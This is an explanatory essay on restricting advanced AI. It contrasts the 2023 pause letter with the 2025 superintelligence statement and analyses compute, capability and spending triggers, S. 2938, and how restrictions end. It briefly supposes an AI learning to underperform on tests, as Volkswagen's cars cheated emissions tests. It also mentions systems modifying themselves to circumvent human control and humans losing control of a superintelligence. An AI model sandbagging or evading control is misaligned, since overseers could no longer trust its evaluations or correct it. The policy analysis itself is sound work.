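# Prohibiting superintelligence versus pausing frontier AI training

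## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

Proposals to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually call for either a pause or a prohibition. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily halts a specified activity, usually the training of AI models above a certain size or capability. A prohibition, or ban, forbids building a specified kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. In most recent proposals, that system is superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

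The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology, published both the best-known call for a pause and the best-known call for a prohibition. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training their strongest models for at least six months. The Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition. The two texts differ in nearly every clause that would matter to someone drafting a law.

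### Training, compute and the frontier

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which fixes how strongly one of the model's simple processing units affects another. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. No programmer writes the rules that the model ends up following, so developers learn much of what it can do only after they have built it.

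Developers have traditionally used most of their computing power for pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Answering users' questions also takes computing power, and recent "reasoning" models need a lot of it because they work through intermediate steps before replying.

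Compute is the computing power used. For a training run, it is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations in a run, from FLOPS, the number the hardware performs per second. A data center that performs 10²⁰ operations a second reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Few organizations can afford the computing for a frontier run, which costs roughly $500 million by their estimate.

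Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but researchers keep finding methods that reach a given level of capability with less compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves two to six times a year. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its GPT-4.5, but does better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. A legal limit set between the two models would restrict GPT-4.5 if it were based on compute, and GPT-5 if it were based on capability.

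Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models existing or in training at a given time. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used the term to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology. The frontier moves as models improve, so GPT-4, which was at the frontier in March 2023, is now far behind it. Superintelligence is a fixed threshold by comparison, because it is defined relative to human ability. A system qualifies if it outperforms everyone at nearly everything, however many FLOP were used to train it.

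Restrictions can also be compared by their trigger, the fact that brings a system or activity under the rule. A rule is input-based if the trigger is something that goes into a system, such as compute or chips, and outcome-based if the trigger is what the system can do.

### The letter of March 2023, clause by clause

The Institute's central demand was that every AI laboratory immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the state of the art, earlier that month.

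The restricted activity is therefore training, but the Institute did not define "more powerful" in the letter, so it is unclear which training runs the pause would cover. The phrase might refer to compute, the number of weights, or performance on tests. A laboratory about to start a training run knows the first two but can only estimate the third. The Institute addressed the problem nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers agree that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not specify one. Elsewhere in the FAQ, it described the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", apparently treating "larger" and "more powerful" as equivalent.

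In early 2023 the difference was small, since developers were getting most of their gains from bigger training runs. It has grown since. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the Institute's president, helped lead the campaign. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he argued that an AI as powerful as GPT-4 could in principle run on vastly less hardware and energy, because a human brain does comparably difficult things on about 20 watts. A pause on larger models would not cover such a system, even if the system were much more capable than GPT-4.

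The same ambiguity affects the work that the letter allowed. The Institute wrote that it wanted no pause on AI development in general, only "a stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger models. In the FAQ it added that the pause would affect a very small pool of actors, and that research and development as a whole could continue, along with the use of systems already on the market. Laboratories were to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, more interpretable and better aligned (more reliably inclined to do what people intend). But if "powerful" refers to capability rather than size, a version of GPT-4 made more accurate by post-training is more powerful than GPT-4, and the Institute was recommending some of the work that it wanted stopped.

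The letter set a minimum of six months for the pause, but no maximum and no condition for ending it. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote to that phrase cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, though these require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier test. The letter also says that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Taken alone, this is a conditional ban, quite close to what the Institute would propose in 2025. But the letter never ties this standard to the six months, and laboratories could have waited out the half year, finished no protocols and resumed training without breaching the central demand. The Institute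 conceded in the FAQ that the governance work it had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Fortune (2023) pointed out that it did not explain how verification would work. The closest it came was a proposal to track highly capable systems and large pools of compute, one of several reforms it urged developers and policymakers to pursue in parallel. The others included new regulators, watermarking, auditing, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. So a verifiable pause depended on means of verification that nobody had yet built. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, made the same point when the six months ran out, in the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts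 Call for Regulation* (2023): "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now."

In the 2023 letter, the Institute wrote that if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". This is a request for law rather than a request to companies, and it is the least developed part of the letter. The Institute did not specify a country, legal instrument or penalty.

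A footnote in the pause letter lists human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as things on which society has "hit pause". In the FAQ, the Institute added the halt that scientists called to recombinant-DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Asilomar is a good precedent for a six-month pause, since the scientists stopped, met, ruled out certain experiments, agreed rules for the others and went back to work. Societies rejected eugenics and human cloning with no restart date in mind, so those examples better suit a prohibition.

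### What followed the letter

No major AI company paused. The Future of Life Institute (2023) itself wrote on May 30, 2023 that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In October, Gizmodo (2023) judged the pause "more like a firing gun". A year after the letter was published, Aguirre (2024) reported in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for even larger models. Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company when he signed, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*.

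OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have spent part of the six months doing roughly what the letter demanded, but without agreeing to it or giving rivals a way to check. Such a halt does not relieve competitive pressure, which is presumably why the Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable.

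Tegmark later presented the letter as an attempt to change the conversation. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti in September 2023. He said his key goal had been to legitimize a worry that people were keeping to themselves for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". But the letter demanded an immediate pause, and once that demand had failed, he had an obvious motive to say he never expected it to succeed. The FAQ from the week after publication partly supports his account. In it, the Institute wrote that the letter could help "channel the political will" for longer-term measures, but also that its central hope was for the racing companies to stop and coordinate. The organizers probably wanted both a pause and a change in the conversation, but expected only the change in the conversation. If so, it is less surprising that the letter lacks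 the defined trigger and method of verification that a rule would need.

The letter worked fairly well as a signal. Axios credited it with helping to make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. A year later, Aguirre could point to an executive order in which President Biden directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration on safe development by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's passage of the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, and the EU had already drafted its law. None of these measures stopped a training run, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's six-month review of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

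The letter also had drawbacks. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that he had declined to sign the letter but was at first glad it existed, and that he came to regret being glad. For years afterwards, he wrote, opponents used the letter to attack anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, assuming that such a person must have wanted the pause.

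### The statement of October 2025

The Institute's 2025 statement, published thirty-one months after the letter, is thirty words long. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not end without both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The launch drew wide attention, mostly for the mix of signatories, as the headline of O'Brien (2025) suggests: *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

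A short context paragraph above the sentence begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring. It then lists concerns raised by many leading AI companies' aim of building superintelligence within the coming decade, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security risks and possible human extinction. The stated purpose is to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence", meaning that people hold this view and also know that others hold it. The Institute printed this purpose at the top of the 2025 statement, whereas Tegmark had explained the 2023 letter this way after the fact.

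The context paragraph also contains the statement's only definition of superintelligence, which is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, with no "significantly". (The web page is dated March 2026 but announces the October 2025 launch.) A system that narrowly beat every human at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition, but the statement would not prohibit it.

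"Development" is also ambiguous. It can mean creating a superintelligent system or all the work that leads to one. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) used the broader meaning, reporting that the signatories wanted to ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who signed this time, read the statement more narrowly: nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, but ordinary AI development may continue. He added that people who believe superintelligence is many years away should expect any reasonable version of the rule to have little effect until then. His reading is sensible, but the "substantial chance" test is his own addition. A legislature would have to choose a test of this kind, because a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late to prevent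 one.

The two conditions are necessary for lifting the ban, but the wording doesn't make them sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition in place after both were met. Scientists would also have to agree that development "will be done" safely before anyone does it. The Institute didn't specify who would measure the scientific consensus or the public buy-in.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, denied that the statement is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In a comment that Hardin reproduces, he called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition fairly well but leaves out public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Without public buy-in, a superintelligence would still be illegal even if every expert thought it safe.

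The 2025 statement is not addressed to anyone in particular. In 2023 the Institute asked the laboratories to act first, and governments to intervene if they did not. In 2025 Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign, because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". He wanted to stigmatize the race until "the U.S. government just steps in". Governments issue prohibitions, so the statement is probably aimed at them, but it contains no plan for what they should do.

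Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, criticized the statement on this point in an exchange that Mowshowitz recounts. Ball argued that people would not enjoy signing any workable version of the policy, since stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with enormous power. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build it, but he objected to the "until proven safe" clause because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that rules on child labor are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's analogy justifies signing a statement of principle, but it helps less with drafting a law, because the legislators who restricted child labor had to settle on an age and a list of jobs.

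Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label is wrong, at least on the narrower reading, because the statement would let a laboratory train a model with ten times GPT-4's compute if the result were only a somewhat better programmer. The 2023 letter would have stopped that training run. The statement would forbid a project using a method so efficient that it could reach superintelligence with less compute than GPT-4 took. The 2023 letter would have allowed that project if read as the Institute explained it in the FAQ, as a pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's.

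| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training a system "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase with no definition; "larger than GPT-4" in the FAQ | Development of superintelligence, with a definition only in the context paragraph |
| **Duration** | At least six months, with no maximum | Indefinite |
| **End condition** | None tied to the pause; laboratories were to write safety protocols in the meantime | No lifting before broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
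| **Addressee** | AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act quickly | None named; in practice, governments |
| **Permitted work** | Other AI research, use of existing products, and work to make current systems safer and more accurate | By implication, everything short of superintelligence, including new frontier models |

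## Choosing what triggers the restriction

The Future of Life Institute tried to stop an activity, training large models, with its 2023 letter and to forbid a result, superintelligence, with its 2025 statement. Legislators face the same choice when they regulate factories, food and cars, and lawyers and economists have learned a good deal about when each option works.

### Plans, methods and results

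*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulations by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Performance-based regulation applies to the output. The government sets a result that firms must achieve or avoid and lets them choose how. Technology-based regulation applies to the work itself and prescribes equipment or steps. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires firms to study their own risks and write procedures for controlling them. A government that wants less smoke from a factory could cap the emissions, require a particular filter, or make the owner identify the sources of the smoke and plan how to reduce it.

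Management-based rules are the least familiar of these, though they are common. After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators began to require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyze what could go wrong in each process and write procedures to prevent it. Meat and poultry processors must identify the points where they can control contamination, set a limit for each, and record whether they stay within it. Some of these rules are weak. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them but lets them ignore the plan.

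In these terms, a ban on superintelligence is performance-based. A compute cap is closest to technology-based regulation, although it limits an input rather than prescribing a method. Laws that require AI developers to write safety frameworks, such as California's SB 53, are management-based.

Coglianese and Lazer think a performance rule is usually best when the government can measure the result cheaply, because firms will look for the least costly way to comply. If the regulated firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, they think the government can sensibly pick one method for all of them. If neither condition holds, they recommend management-based rules, since the firms know far more than the government about what would work.

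Frontier AI seems to meet neither condition. No agreed test shows whether a system is superintelligent, and training methods change from year to year. So the theory points to management-based regulation, which is roughly what American legislators have adopted so far. But this kind of regulation lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision a prohibition is meant to take away from them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar complaint about current law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI says that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, within two years.

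In a footnote, Coglianese and Lazer count a result as measurable if the government can calculate it from the inputs. For example, it can calculate a power plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel burned. If training compute predicted capability as reliably as fuel use predicts emissions, a compute cap would be a cheap way to enforce an outcome-based rule. Compute is a less reliable predictor, and much of the dispute over compute thresholds is about how much less reliable it is.

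### How outcome rules fail

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the supposed superiority of performance-based rules is largely conjecture, and that they work poorly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance. He gives examples in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Medicine makers met a standard for child-resistant containers with caps that adults could hardly open, so some left the bottles open. Car makers designed air bags that passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

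In each case regulators cared about one thing and tested another. An outcome-based rule such as a superintelligence ban would also rely on a proxy, because a court cannot observe "all cognitive tasks" and would have to use some set of tests. Test scores are probably a closer proxy for capability than FLOP, but developers can train a model to do well or badly on a known test. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognized test conditions and cut emissions during the test. An AI system might learn to underperform on a test without anyone programming it to.

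Coglianese also notes that performance rules differ in who must prove compliance. Because superintelligence is so hard to measure, who bears that burden may matter more than how the law defines it. Prosecutors who must show that a planned system would be superintelligent will rarely succeed before it exists, while developers who must show that it would not be may have trouble getting approval for anything much stronger than current models.

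### Drink-driving, and when the law acts

Drink-driving law uses both kinds of trigger. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, and American states forbid it directly, usually as reckless driving. But most states also make it an offense to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more, however well the person drives. That limit is a proxy for danger. It is over-inclusive because it covers harmless cases, such as people who would get home safely at 0.09, and under-inclusive because it misses harmful ones, such as a tired novice who is dangerous at 0.05. States accept both errors because police can measure alcohol at the roadside before a crash happens, and because drivers can count their drinks. States can still prosecute dangerous drivers below the limit for reckless driving.

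A blood-alcohol limit can stay fixed because human bodies hardly change. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, so a fixed compute limit would soon become too high.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule, such as a 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit, is set before anyone acts, while much of the content of a standard, such as "do not drive recklessly", is decided afterward, when a court applies it. Rules take more work to write because somebody must work out the right number in advance, but standards take more work to use because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to decide it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out how a rule applies to them.

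Whether the trigger is a rule or a standard is a separate question from whether it is an input or an outcome. A ban on any model that scores above 90 percent on a named test is a rule about an outcome, while a duty to take reasonable care during training is a standard about conduct. The 2025 definition of superintelligence, with its "significantly" and "essentially all", is a standard about an outcome. Standards are ordinarily tolerable because a jury can decide whether one driver was reckless, and others learn from the verdict. With superintelligence, the event that led to the first court case might also be the catastrophe. If the statute contains only a standard, some agency has to decide beforehand what it means, for instance by ruling on planned training runs, and the criteria for those rulings need to be published. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump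 administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria", which leaves developers facing the uncertainty of a standard without the guidance a rule would give.

The argument for acting before harm occurs comes from Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He compares letting victims sue with regulating in advance on four considerations: whether the government or private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than any government does, which favors liability. Running costs also favor liability a little, since courts act only after something goes wrong. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and if humans lost control of a superintelligence,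 there might be no functioning court in which to sue. The case for prior restriction is strong for that kind of harm. Liability may still be worth keeping alongside a ban, since Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better. Regulators misjudge risks, and the threat of a lawsuit deters less when defendants may escape suit or go bankrupt.

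### Training compute as a first filter

What a regulator can know about an AI system depends on its stage of development. Before training, the developer can say how many chips it will use and for how long, but can predict the model's capabilities only roughly. During training, it can test saved versions of the unfinished model. After training, evaluators can test the finished model, but by then the developer can use it internally and it could be stolen. After release, users find abilities that the evaluators missed. An input-based trigger can operate before training, while an outcome-based trigger becomes more accurate but less useful for prevention at each later stage.

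*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for compute as the trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterward. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or ten to eleven weeks on 50,000 such chips. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without learning how the model works. A compute threshold also exempts small firms and universities without a special clause, because they cannot afford that much computing.

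Heim and Koessler also argued that the trigger is hard to evade, because a developer who trained with less compute to stay under the threshold would generally get a weaker and less risky model. This is the best feature of compute as a trigger, but the argument assumes that training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, though they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly rather than disappear.

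Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as an initial filter. The developer of a model that crosses the threshold must notify the government and run tests, and the results determine what precautions the developer must take. The threshold can be crude because the tests correct its mistakes. A harmless model caught by the filter only goes through an unnecessary evaluation, whereas a ban with the same trigger would stop anyone from building it. Their argument therefore doesn't by itself justify a compute-based prohibition. At most it supports a temporary hold above the threshold, since they would allow precautionary measures that a regulator can later lift.

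In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that even the modest version would fail, citing small models that outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters, or weights. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute depends on how much data a model processes as well as on its number of parameters. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may have used more FLOP than a large model trained on much less.

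She argued more convincingly that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over any other number. She also noted that the policies left out details of how to count FLOP, so developers could count in whatever way kept them under the threshold. She proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would suit a regulator who wants to monitor the leading models, but it would work badly as a prohibition. It would forbid the strongest few models every year whether or not they were dangerous, and would allow most new models even in a year when most of them were dangerous.

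Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for. They were largely right about the laws of 2024, which mostly used compute to require reports and tests. Anyone who wants to use compute to forbid training has to answer all of her objections.

### Triggers since reasoning models

Dean Ball, the policy writer who criticized the superintelligence statement as unworkable, argues against compute thresholds with Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their main evidence is o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Training thresholds don't count the computing done when a model answers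 a question, as *Beyond Training* (2026) also observes. It lists other ways, first identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for a developer to reach frontier capability while staying below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, expanding an existing one or reusing parts of one.

It has become harder to define what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later refinement usually added about 1 percent to the total. Industry observers quoted by Ball and Ramakrishnan now put that share at 10 to 20 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. They also ask about a model that keeps learning after release, and about one trained with modest compute but designed by a much larger AI system. A regulator can answer these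 questions, but different states may answer them differently. That is a nuisance under a reporting law, but under a prohibition the answer determines whether someone has committed an offense.

Regulators lose more than one reliable number. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how, when capability depended mainly on scale, they could see who was acquiring chips and energy and roughly predict what the resulting model would do. *Beyond Training* still treats training compute as a useful pre-screen, though, so Heim and Koessler's modest claim has held up fairly well.

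Fixed thresholds also cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting the threshold rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capability, so a threshold meant to keep developers away from superintelligence would have to fall. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move it in either direction. A drafter has to decide whether the threshold is meant to limit the regulator's workload, which requires raising it, or to limit danger, which requires lowering it. The strict caps that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects from published proposals vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

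Capability is the obvious alternative trigger, and the leading developers already use it in their safety policies. They set thresholds for what a model can do in cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the companies chose these thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, although legislation increasingly requires companies to have them.

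Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous capabilities as a legal trigger for two reasons. Such capabilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure and may not yet be determinate. Developers also have a reason not to look for a dangerous capability if finding one brings a restriction. This second objection is serious if the law leaves testing to the developer's discretion, but much weaker if a different trigger, such as compute or spending, obliges the developer to test and lets outsiders check the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that compute and capability thresholds are not substitutes because they serve different purposes.

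Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and that list changes more slowly than the models do. Regulating companies also covers risks that don't come from any single model, such as careless protection of a valuable algorithm. For inspections and reporting, this trigger is probably the most durable option. It cannot define what a prohibition forbids, though, because a superintelligence would be no safer if its developer spent less than $1 billion a year.

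Legislators can also combine triggers, and the result depends heavily on whether they join them with "or" or "and". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* examines this in several texts, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Text | What brings a general-purpose model under it | Effect of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), interim definition | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | None; compute is the only test |
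| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10²⁶ operations, **or** enough compute to expect the performance that 10²⁶ gave in 2024 | Wider: efficient models count too |
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10²⁶ operations **and** a training cost above $100 million | Narrower: cheap models drop out as computing prices fall |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, **or** a European Commission decision that a model is equivalent | Wider: regulators can add models below the line |

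SB 1047's sponsors changed the "or" to an "and" after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. This had no short-term effect, because any run of 10²⁶ operations then cost more than $100 million. Over time, the bill's main error would have changed from covering too much to covering too little. A drafter who fears missing one superintelligence more than delaying a few products should join triggers with "or".

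All these numbers depend on developers' own reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the United States, the European Union and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should be scrutinized and what officials can measure, and that description fits every row in the table.

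### Two definitions in one bill: S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) about three weeks before the superintelligence statement came out. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a committee member, became a cosponsor (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). It contains both an input-based and an outcome-based definition, and uses them for entirely different purposes.

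An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who develops such a system must take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that fails to do so may not release the system and must pay at least $1 million per day of violation. At that minimum rate, the fine would take about 500 days to equal the cost of one frontier training run. The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the senators evidently wanted the duties to begin early, which a compute trigger makes possible. But they defined the system as one that "was trained", so a company could argue that no advanced system exists until its run passes 10²⁶ operations. Adding "or is intended to be trained" would close the gap.

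The number would be hard to change. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is about as difficult as passing a new law. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold itself.

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" by ability. The system must exhibit all of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it does:

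- It enables a device or software to operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It enables a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across *most* domains or tasks.
- It enables a device or software to potentially modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

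The bill's definition sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement in one respect, since a system that only equaled people at most tasks would pass the second test. But it sets a higher bar in another, because a system that outperformed everyone at everything but could not alter itself would fall outside the definition. The bill does not specify whether "human" performance means an average person's or an expert's. Words like "potentially" and "plausibly" would also be open to dispute at trial.

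None of that matters much as the bill stands, because the definition of superintelligence carries no duty or penalty for developers. It appears only in instructions for the Energy Department to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Developers' obligations depend on the number of operations used in training, so a company that used 2 × 10²⁶ to train a system that only forecast the weather would have to join the program, while one that built a superintelligence with 5 × 10²⁵ would have no obligations under the bill.

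This division is sensible for a bill meant to gather evidence. The enforceable duties depend on the trigger that can be measured, while officials study the one that nobody can yet measure. The division resembles the filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, but without their second stage. A developer that takes part and hands over what the department requests may release its model even if the test results are bad. S. 2938 is therefore neither a pause nor a prohibition. Adding a sentence that makes superintelligence illegal would not be enough to turn it into a ban, because prosecutors would have to prove all three characteristics, including the risk to humanity, ideally before the system existed.

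### Matching the trigger to the danger

An outcome-based rule backed by liability is usually the better choice for harms that people can detect and repair. If a medical chatbot gives bad advice, tests on the finished product will often reveal it, the developer can correct it, and victims can sue. A compute threshold would add little, since a small model can give equally bad advice.

If the harm would be irreversible, a restriction has to be triggered by something officials can observe before the dangerous system exists, which means compute, chips, spending, or the abilities of earlier and weaker models. All of these triggers can also catch harmless systems, and how much that matters depends on how long the restriction lasts. A six-month pause on training above 10²⁶ operations would delay a harmless model by six months, while a permanent ban with the same trigger would block it forever. An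 input-based trigger is therefore easier to defend for a pause than for a prohibition.

The speed of progress determines how precise the statute should be. If the relation between compute and capability were steady, Congress could write a compute threshold into law and review it every few years. At the current rate of improvement, a threshold fixed by statute will soon be too high, so an agency needs the power to lower it without new legislation. Fast progress also weakens outcome-based triggers. If a model can gain a dangerous ability in the weeks between evaluations, the law has to require tests at set points during training as well as at the end.

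No single trigger is enough, because superintelligence is hard to measure and perhaps impossible to undo, and progress toward it is fast. Drink-driving law is probably the best model. The statute would forbid superintelligence itself, so that a developer with an unusually efficient method could not build it legally. It would also require permission for any project above a set level of either compute or spending, and let officials test the model during training. Most prosecutions would then be for training without permission, which is much easier to prove than superintelligence, just as a failed breath test is easier to prove than reckless driving.

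## Setting how long the restriction lasts and what ends it

After choosing a trigger, a drafter still has to decide when developers may start again. Most proposals use one of four designs: a fixed term, a renewable term, a restriction that lasts until stated conditions hold, or a permanent ban. In practice, these differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts, which matters because legislatures often fail to act.

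### Who has to act

With a fixed term, the legislature chooses the end date when it passes the law. If nobody acts later, development resumes on that date, whatever researchers have learned by then. People who think the danger remains have to win a new vote to extend the restriction. In 1994, for example, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A fixed date helps developers and investors plan, but developers can also just wait for the restriction to expire.

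Under a renewable term, a legislature or agency decides at each deadline whether the restriction continues, and the effect depends on the default. A sunset clause ends the restriction unless somebody renews it, so its supporters must make their case each time, while a review clause continues it unless somebody ends it, which leaves developers to argue for ending it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, suggests sunset clauses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* as one guard against abuse by the institutions that restrain AI. Repeated renewal can still turn a one-year restriction into what is in effect a standing one. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable changes to human embryos.

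A conditional restriction has no fixed end date and lasts until somebody certifies that the conditions hold, so any delay prolongs it and developers bear the burden of proof. Drug makers already have the same burden, since they cannot sell a medicine until a regulator accepts their evidence.

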